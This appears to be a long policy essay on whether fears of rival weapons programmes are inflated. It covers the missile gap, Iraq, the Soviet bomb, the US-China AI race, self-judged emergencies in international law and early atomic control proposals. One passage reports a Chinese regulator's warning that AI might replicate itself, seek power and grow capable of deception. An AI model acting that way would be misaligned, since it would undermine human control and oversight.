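Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for Soviet inferiority in missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The gap Washington had feared did eventually appear, partly because of American attempts to close it.

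### Iraq's weapons

In August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. That October the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One main piece of evidence for the nuclear claim was a purchase of aluminium tubes. The Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented. The version the administration gave the public left out many of these doubts.

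The analysts had reason to be pessimistic. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than the agencies had believed, and in 2002 few analysts wanted to underestimate it again. But United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

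The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in the autumn of 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had let people suspect otherwise, partly to frighten Iran. In July 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that American intelligence agencies had overstated most of their main judgments about Iraq's weapons or lacked the evidence for them. By then the war had killed thousands of Iraqi civilians, and the violence that followed killed more than 100,000.

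The case of Iraq's weapons is much worse than the missile gap. In 1957 nobody could count Soviet missiles, but in 2003 inspectors were already checking the claims in Iraq, and the American government invaded before they finished.

### A danger that came early

Governments have also underestimated threats, so past exaggeration is not a reason to discount every warning. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the CIA thought the Soviet Union might have one by mid-1950 but would most probably need until mid-1953. Groves had expected it to take much longer. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its 1953 estimate in a report dated 20 September, three weeks later.

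The CIA underestimated both how much the Soviet government was willing to spend on the bomb and how much it had learned from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was nearly a copy of it.

These five cases show that governments are bad at estimating a secret programme from outside, and that an error can last for years if nobody can check. They don't show how often governments exaggerate, because people remember the spectacular errors and forget the estimates that were about right.

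### Does an honest mistake justify anything?

Suppose a policeman sees a man pull a phone from his coat, has good reason to think it is a gun, and shoots him dead. Few people would call the policeman a murderer, but the man had threatened nobody and never lost his right not to be shot. A passer-by who saw the phone and could have knocked the policeman's arm aside should have done so, which is hard to explain if the shooting was fully justified.

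The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), separated what is wrong given the facts from what is wrong given the evidence. Leaders can act only on the evidence they have, so it is unfair to blame them for not knowing what nobody could have known. But the facts matter for what the state owes the people it harmed. A reasonable false belief may excuse the leaders, but it doesn't make the victims fair targets, and the state should still compensate them.

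The leaders must also have had a right to their belief. In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. He sincerely believes it will arrive, but it sinks. Clifford thought the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths, and would have been just as guilty had the ship arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was safe.

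By this standard, the atomic scientists did nothing wrong in fearing a German bomb in 1939. Acheson has no such excuse for the parts of NSC-68 that he knew exaggerated the threat. Officials who ignored the inspectors in Iraq seem to have acted much like the shipowner.

How carefully a government must check a threat depends on who would be harmed if it is wrong. The false belief in a missile gap mostly cost American taxpayers money, although it also fed an arms race that endangered everyone. Racing to superintelligence on a false belief could kill people in countries that were never part of the dispute, so it needs stronger evidence than building missiles that are never launched.

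### Who promoted the idea of an AI race?

"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), an unpublished paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies spread the idea that the United States is racing China. One of the co-authors told the story for general readers in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

The AI case begins with China's 2017 AI plan, which American companies soon found useful in arguing against regulation. In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had tried to win favour in Beijing, including by jogging round Tiananmen Square.

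Defence contractors used the argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. According to Transformer, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

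In 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI's reply warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that Google and Anthropic also wrote about competition with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

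Rendall and colleagues quote an earlier essay in which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think this resembles past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the real race to AGI as mostly between American companies.

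All this shows that many people had a motive to exaggerate, but not that they were wrong. The Air Force had a motive in 1957, and so did the refugee scientists in 1939, who wanted Hitler to lose. The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic has pressed for strict controls on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, wants to sell them. Critics have interests too, since the claim that China isn't racing helps people who want to slow AI down. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of the groups that shaped Biden's policy towards China, so its account at least goes against its own funder.

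### How far behind is China?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare this with 1957, when Sputnik, a satellite the size of a beach ball, was taken as proof that America was falling behind. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that those who say China would win if America slowed down misread what China can do.

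Chinese AI is easier to check than Soviet missiles were, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and anyone can test them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index and measures how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of about six and a half months across dozens of tests.

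Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's 2025 AI Index used scores from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In February 2025 the best American model scored only 1.7% higher than the best Chinese one, down from 9.3% a year earlier. But votes measure how pleasant and useful the answers are to ordinary users, who seldom ask questions hard enough to separate the strongest models. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts the American lead at two to three months, while Trump puts it at a year or more.

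The gap in resources is much larger. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wang's warning about Chinese spending, though he may have been counting something else.

These figures leave out secret models. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that Chinese companies have models they don't release, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. American companies also hold models back. Test scores also don't measure military power. The same article argues that a few months' lead matters little on the battlefield because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, and that China can bring its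 technology companies into military work faster than the United States can.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". This assumes that China would keep moving at the same speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues, however, that Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that already work, and sometimes rely on smuggled chips or theft. The article estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven.

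If so, American companies that held back each new model for six months would also delay Chinese companies in learning from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on the computing power that American companies may use would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. These are one author's rough estimates, and they apply only while China is behind, because a country close enough to lead would no longer depend on learning from its rival's models.

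### What does China want?

In 1957 the Air Force mistakenly inferred how many missiles the Soviet Union would build from how many its factories could build. The Soviets could have built many more early missiles, but they chose to wait for a better design. People could easily make the same mistake with AI, by taking China's ability to race for superintelligence as proof that it is racing.

Much of what Beijing publishes is about using AI widely, not about reaching superintelligence first. Minval Politika reports that the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but doesn't make clear what the percentages measure. The plan's purposes include raising industrial productivity and coping with an ageing population. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis partly to the government's priorities and partly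 to limits on the industry. Chinese companies are short of chips and might aim for the frontier if they had more.

Chinese officials also warn about AI. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), the country's internet regulator wrote in its 2025 safety framework that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. In its 2026 update, the regulator added that AI is increasingly capable of deception. Xi also spoke of human control at a conference in July, but he then objected to countries stretching the idea of national security in AI, an apparent reference to American chip controls.

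China also appears to see itself in a contest. In an article on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen worried most that deepfakes and influence campaigns would upset social stability, and then about cyberattacks. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as fearmongering. According to The Cipher Brief, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030.

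The Chinese company Z.AI is openly working on AI systems that can improve themselves, the step that frightens people most. Tang Jie, a co-founder, told his staff in July that the company would spend two years on this and would also invest heavily in safety. Mint reports that he called it the "Touch High Project". American companies have similar projects, and Z.AI's plan does not prove that there is a government programme. But it makes it harder to claim that nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence.

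The evidence fits a government that wants to be the strongest power in AI, mainly by using it everywhere, and that worries about losing control of it. It doesn't show that the government is determined to reach superintelligence first so that it can rule other countries, but it doesn't rule this out either, since a government with such a plan would have little reason to publish it.

### Is the AI threat inflated?

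The claim that China is a serious and close competitor easily passes Kaufmann's tests. Many disinterested experts agree with it, and anyone can download the Chinese models and check.

The stronger claim, that China will dominate the world unless America wins, is less well supported. It holds only if AI advances suddenly, the leader gains enough of an advantage to defeat nuclear deterrence, the Chinese government would use that advantage for conquest, and an American slowdown would give China the lead. These conditions are largely independent, and speakers who treat all four as settled are doing what Kaufmann warned about. Some also apply a double standard, assuming the worst about China's secret intentions and the best about whether anyone will lose control of AI. This criticism applies less to Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who both take the danger of losing control seriously.

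The same tests should apply to people who think the race is a fiction. It would be inconsistent to treat the internet regulator's warnings about AI as sincere but Chen's talk of a battleground as rhetoric. The Soviet bomb should also make them careful, because experts in the 1940s underestimated how quickly a determined country could catch up by copying.

A false alarm can also become true by provoking China into the race that Rendall and colleagues doubt it has joined. There are already signs of this. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a system that finds security flaws automatically, Beijing reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had done so. Someone in Washington could see this as proof that China is racing, even if people in Beijing see it as a response to an American weapon.

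## Who may decide that an emergency exists?

Washington and Beijing can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If fear of a rival's AI can ever excuse breaking the rules, someone has to decide whether the fear is well founded. At present, the government that is afraid makes that decision, and it also gains the exemption. It is therefore likely to claim the exemption too often, even when it is acting in good faith.

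A government might use an exemption to waive safety tests for its own companies, or to break a treaty that limits the size of their AI systems, rather than to attack a data centre.

### Why states judge for themselves

A country under invasion can't wait for a verdict. Its evidence may come from a spy who would die if the government published it. No court can compel a great power to appear, so the likely judges are other governments, which have interests of their own and may not suffer if they get it wrong. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, told other governments while negotiating a treaty renouncing war in 1928 that each nation "alone is competent to decide" when it must fight in self-defence.

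These are good reasons to let a state judge first whether an emergency exists, but they don't show that nobody may review its judgment afterwards, as a jury may review a householder's decision to hit a burglar.

Speed and secrecy are less of an obstacle to outside review than governments claim. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Kennedy's advisers deliberated in secret until the 22nd, when he announced a naval blockade. The Organization of American States voted to support it the next day, and on the 25th the American ambassador showed the photographs to the United Nations Security Council. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later explained why the government had not called the blockade self-defence. He thought that if a threatening deployment counted as an armed attack, every country could decide for itself when to use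 force, and nobody could usefully criticise the decision.

Kennedy would probably have gone ahead without the vote, and the United States had most of the influence in the organisation that held it. But even in the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, his government put its evidence before others within days. A large data centre takes months or years to build, so outsiders would usually have longer than that to examine a claim about a rival's AI, though they might not during an intelligence explosion.

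### Locke and Kant

The English philosopher John Locke gave the familiar objection to people judging their own disputes in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that without a government, everyone may punish those who wrong them, but he thought it "unreasonable for men to be judges in their own cases". Self-love, he argued, makes people favour themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. His remedy was civil government, but he noted that the rulers of independent states have no government over them.

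In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that even good-natured people would be insecure without a common judge, because each would have the right to do what seemed right and good to him, whatever the others thought. His objection therefore applies even when the one deciding is unbiased. Kant accepted that, among states in this condition, an alarming growth in one state's power could give its neighbours a right to attack first. He took this as a reason for states to leave that condition by forming a league that could settle disputes as a court does, which weakens the argument's apparent support for a state that fears its rival's AI.

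A government can address Locke's worry by asking its own sceptics to attack the evidence, or by letting a legislature see the intelligence. Kant's worry would remain, because even the most scrupulous finding by Washington is only Washington's opinion, which Beijing has no reason to accept. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant called Grotius and Vattel "sorry comforters" because governments quoted them to justify wars but had never given one up because of their arguments.

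### The German defence at Nuremberg

At the Nuremberg trial of 1945 and 1946, lawyers for the German leaders defended the invasion of Norway, whose neutrality Churchill had wanted to breach, as a way to forestall an Allied landing. They also argued that Germany alone could decide whether preventive action was necessary, under the reservations many governments had attached to the Kellogg-Briand Pact. The judges replied that any claim of self-defence must be "subject to investigation and adjudication if international law is ever to be enforced". The French history site PHDN reproduces this part of the judgment.

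The judges then tested the invasion against the *Caroline* formula and read the German navy's own records. On 23 March 1940 its operations staff wrote that they did not expect a mass British move into Norwegian waters at that time, and three days later an admiral noted that a British landing was "not considered serious". The Allies had a plan to occupy Norwegian ports, but the German plans were further along. The judges concluded that Germany had wanted bases for attacking Britain and France.

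So a court can discover what a government really believed, though here it took more than six years and the capture of the government's archives. All the judges came from the four main victors, and no court examined Britain's decision to mine Norwegian waters.

### Judging afterwards

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter lets a state that suffers an armed attack defend itself at once, before the Security Council has acted. The state must immediately report its defensive measures to the Council, and its right to self-defense lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The United States and China can each veto those Council measures.

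The Nicaragua case showed how this works against a great power. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the American claim that the United States was defending Nicaragua's neighbours when it supported Nicaraguan rebels and mined the country's harbours. The judges noted that the United States had not reported its actions to the UN Security Council, as would be expected of a state that believed it was acting in self-defence. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and that October it vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment.

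States can also plead necessity for breaking other obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea. Under Article 26, necessity never excuses breaking the most basic rules, which include the ban on aggression. A government could therefore plead necessity for abandoning an AI treaty, but not for a war of aggression.

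The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), in which the court held that a state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying that the project threatened the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The court accepted that the environment could be an essential interest, but found that Hungary could have dealt with the dangers in other ways, such as treating the river water. Hungary had also helped to create the situation by asking first to slow the work down and then to speed it up, before abandoning it. The court ruled by fourteen votes to one that Hungary had not been entitled to stop.

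The judges said that a distant peril could count as imminent, provided that its distance made it no less certain and inevitable. That would cover the asteroid that is ten years away, but not a rival's dominance through AI, which depends on several events that may never happen.

### When a state's survival is at stake

An advocate of racing could find more comfort in the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the closest international judges have come to Walzer's doctrine. The UN General Assembly had asked whether threatening or using such weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split seven to seven, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war, but that it could not say definitively whether using them would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when "the very survival of a State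 would be at stake".

Three of the seven dissenters thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful. One of them, Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone, complained that his colleagues had invented the idea of state survival. His colleagues also left open who decides when a state's survival is at stake, and a nuclear power will naturally assume that it gets to decide.

The opinion gives racing little support, however, because the judges didn't grant permission by saying they couldn't answer the question. Bedjaoui himself wrote that it would be foolhardy to put a state's survival above the survival of mankind. That objection applies to a government that would risk losing control of superintelligence to save its own independence.

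### "Which it considers necessary"

The most explicit claim that a country may decide for itself whether an emergency exists comes from trade law. Under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long read the words "it considers" as leaving the final decision to each country.

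Russia relied on the article after blocking Ukrainian road and rail traffic to Kazakhstan in 2016. According to the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), Russia wanted the panel hearing the case only to note that it had invoked the exception. The United States, which had condemned Russia's conduct in Ukraine, agreed with Russia on this point. Its trade office, USTR (2017), wrote to the chairman that the matter could not be resolved through the World Trade Organization. The USTR's *Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2018) called the exception "self-judging and not subject to review".

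The panel disagreed, concluding that the article is "not totally 'self-judging'" and that the panel had to evaluate objectively whether Russia had met its requirements (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2019). Whether there was an emergency was a question of fact. Russia had much more freedom in choosing its response, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures were a plausible way to protect its security.

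Russia still won. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*, the panel found that Russia was justified in the circumstances. The emergency was the breakdown in its relations with Ukraine after 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and the panel thought it didn't matter who had caused it. Under Article 25, a plea of necessity would have failed because Russia had contributed to the emergency. An outside judge is therefore not enough unless the rule the judge applies also excludes emergencies that a state has made for itself.

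Losing at the WTO might not have changed much either. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on a trade-law blog, predicted that the United States would ignore a ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs. WTO panels ruled against those tariffs in December 2022. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments. The same month, China complained to the WTO about American limits on chip exports, and the United States again answered that national security was not a matter for the organisation.

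### Making false alarms expensive

After the invasion of Iraq, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to permit some preventive force without leaving the decision to the attacker (*The Preventive Use of Force*, 2004). A government that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial commission enter the country it attacked afterwards to check whether the evidence had been true. If it had not been, the attacker would face penalties, such as paying compensation. Governments that had opposed an attack would also have to answer for their judgment if the danger turned out to be real. If the Council was deadlocked, a coalition of democracies could hear the case.

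A penalty for false claims raises how sure a government must be of a threat before attacking is in its interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war brings the attacker losses of 30 and gains of 50 if the threat was real. If the threat was not real, the attacker still gains 10, because the war removes a hostile regime. Attacking is then worthwhile whenever the attacker thinks the threat is more than 50% likely to be real. If a false claim brings a penalty of 40, that threshold rises to 75%. A government that privately doubted its own evidence would then have a reason to wait for the inspectors.

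Banta (2018) groups this plan with one by the political scientist Michael Doyle as proposals for "cosmopolitan preventive war". Both try to avoid the permissiveness of the Bush administration's doctrine while giving equal weight to people in every country. Other ethicists rejected the attempt. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a moral critique, disputes the argument that preventive force can be justified in some circumstances. A fair hearing in New York can make an unfounded attack on an engineer in Inner Mongolia less likely, but it doesn't make her liable to attack.

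The scheme fits Iraq better than AI. A commission can search a country for chemical weapons. If someone had bombed a half-finished data centre, the commission could confirm what had been built, but nobody could tell what its owners would have done with it. Penalties would have to depend on claims that inspectors can check, such as how many chips the site contained.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

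*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a treaty drafted in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a level that some existing models, including one of DeepSeek's, already exceed. Anyone who broke the treaty's limits without authorisation would count as trying to build superintelligence, so judges would not have to guess anyone's intentions.

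Article XII allows a member state to sabotage or even bomb a project if there is "credible evidence" that someone is using it to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state must publish what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members agree not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. An Executive Council then reviews the action and can call for sanctions or make an offending state give up AI hardware.

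The treaty also has a procedure for complaints before anyone uses force. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. These deadlines are a good reply to the argument that AI moves too fast for outside judges. But a state may skip the gentler measures in an emergency, and it would decide for itself whether an emergency exists.

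The Council is the weakest part. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Apparently, neither could be found at fault unless it voted against itself, and one of them could refuse an inspection of its own data centres. If the two jointly struck a third country's project, they would review their own strike. Buchanan and Keohane's commission would at least be impartial, and under their proposal an attacker would have to make its case before striking.

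Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American bombing of Iran in June 2025, and in both cases the attackers judged the danger for themselves.

### Who would enforce a verdict?

Nobody could force the United States or China to pay a penalty or hand over its chips. Kant would have called this the lack of a common judge.

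But a verdict can still make ignoring the rules more expensive. In November 1990 the Security Council authorised the use of force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and other governments paid about $54 billion of the war's roughly $61 billion cost. In 2003 the United States failed to win the Council's approval for invading Iraq. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory, and American taxpayers bore nearly all the cost. That expense did not prevent the invasion. A state racing to AI dominance may care even less about its allies' money, but it still depends on them, since the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands.

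### What a government could show to outsiders

A government that claims an AI emergency makes several claims at once, some much easier to check than others. It could prove that a rival is running an enormous project, because satellites can detect the buildings and their heat, and purchase records can show where chips went. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total, so defectors and whistleblowers could also reveal a good deal.

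It would be harder to prove what a secret system can do, since outsiders can't test it without its owner's help. And there may be almost no evidence on the question that matters most morally, which is whether the rival would use the system to conquer anyone.

Secrecy need not prevent a hearing. Governments already pass intelligence to the IAEA, whose staff must keep it confidential. A small panel could examine secret evidence about AI in the same way. As in commercial arbitration, each side could name a member, and the two could agree on a third, perhaps from a country such as Brazil or Indonesia that has no AI project at stake. If Beijing refused to take part, Washington could still show its evidence to others, who could learn something from its willingness to do so.

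A racing government could also let outsiders check its own behaviour. If it says that the emergency leaves no time for ordinary safety rules, foreign experts could test its systems and say how much danger skipping those rules adds. The rival would not have to consent.

### A strong and smart president

On 14 September 2026, Donald Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that America had one. He added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

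The remark was made in a social media post and may not express a considered theory of government. It was also less extreme than it sounds, because Trump was not saying that the government should leave AI alone. He claimed to have "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies already, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. He also said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails*, 2026). In June he had issued two directives that Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read as a turn towards caution. In July he told a reporter "We're looking at controls", though not ones that would put America second to China (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026).

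There is also a respectable argument for letting the president decide. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the American people, through the president they elect, to the soldier using AI. An elected president can act quickly, can see the secret evidence, and has to answer to voters.

But in that one post Trump decided that winning is everything, that America must therefore keep its lead, and that nobody except the president needs to check how it does so. He was judging his own case, which would be a mistake even if he were as strong and smart as he says. Intelligence doesn't remove the partiality that worried Locke, who thought that a single ruler judging his own case, with a multitude at his command, was worse than no government at all. Voters can't judge evidence that the president keeps secret, and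 foreigners can't vote in American elections.

Every later president would also inherit the rule, whether or not they were strong and smart. If a strong and smart leader is all the control AI needs, Xi Jinping could claim that his own leadership is enough.

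## What did the United States owe, and do, when it alone had the atomic bomb?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949, which came years earlier than most American officials expected. No state since has come so close to the position that advocates of an AI race want to reach. During those four years, scientists and officials argued about what the United States owed the rest of the world, and in 1946 the American government formally offered to give the weapon up.

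### The case for approaching Moscow early

Before anyone had an atomic bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling the weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years written partly with AI in mind, describes his meetings with Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August. Bohr expected Moscow to be much harder to reassure once the weapon existed, and he warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that a temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He left thinking he had made an impression, but in September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr was leaking nothing to the Russians.

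In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by the refugee physicist James Franck, urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. The Franck Report proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of other countries, in a desert or on a barren island. The scientists expected other countries to catch up within a few years whatever the United States did. They also thought that a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it on a city would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted a ban. A few days later four senior physicists who advised the government, including Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

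Henry Stimson, the secretary of war responsible for the Manhattan Project, took longer to reach a similar view. In a paper he gave Truman in July 1945, he still hoped to use the American head start to make the Soviet government grant its citizens more freedom. He dropped that idea in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September (Stimson, 1945), because he now thought the Soviets would only resent such a demand. He proposed that Washington approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three agreed that none of them would use one without the others' consent. Other countries could join later. Stimson thought that continuing to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would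 make the Soviets work harder to get their own.

Stimson also wrote that the only way to make a man trustworthy is to trust him. This is doubtful advice for dealing with Stalin, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. Experts had told him the Soviets could build a bomb without help in four to twenty years, so the United States could not choose whether they would have one, but it might affect how hostile they were when they got it. Patterson agreed in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, and pointed out that Stimson had not suggested telling anyone how to make the weapon.

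The cabinet was divided. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, compared the idea to appeasing Hitler. In October Truman told reporters that if other countries were going to catch up, they would have to do it "on their own hook".

### When the plant is the warning

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company in Tennessee. Oppenheimer supplied most of the physics. Their report is usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

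Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected a ban on atomic weapons policed by inspectors. The materials and plants that produce atomic power can also produce bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what the operators intended. They estimated that guarding against theft at a single uranium enrichment plant would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Scientists good enough to catch a clever cheat would find the work dreary, and every question would imply that the host country was lying. Countries would also suspect one another, which would give each a reason to start a secret programme.

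The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. The plan relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls it controls every later step in producing atomic energy. The Authority would run all the mines, the refineries, and the reactors and enrichment plants capable of making bomb material. Countries and companies could still do research and operate safer reactors with fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would do its own research, even on explosives, because it had to know before anyone else which work was safe and which was dangerous.

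Inspection then becomes much simpler because any national mine is unlawful, as is a reactor or enrichment plant above the permitted size. Finding one is warning enough, and nobody has to prove what the government meant to do with it.

Barnard and colleagues accepted that a few UN guards could not stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its own territory. They wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that if one country seized those inside its borders, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond. The plan therefore included no special punishment and relied instead on denying a cheat any lead.

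The plan had a technical mistake. Barnard and colleagues hoped to "denature" the fuel leased to countries by mixing it with other isotopes, so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. They admitted that the method was not foolproof, but the public took it for a solution, and it does not really work. The politics of the transition were harder still. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs to the Authority in stages over some years, and if the plan collapsed along the way, it would still have most of the facilities. Barnard and colleagues left the date for ending bomb production to negotiation. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year in a five-year programme.

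### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but changed the terms in three ways that mattered to Moscow.

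Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. He also wanted to remove the veto in these cases, so that none of the five great powers could block the punishment of itself or a friend. His reason was that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only when the whole system, including the punishments, was working. The earlier report had left that timing open, and Baruch chose the option that required the least of his own country.

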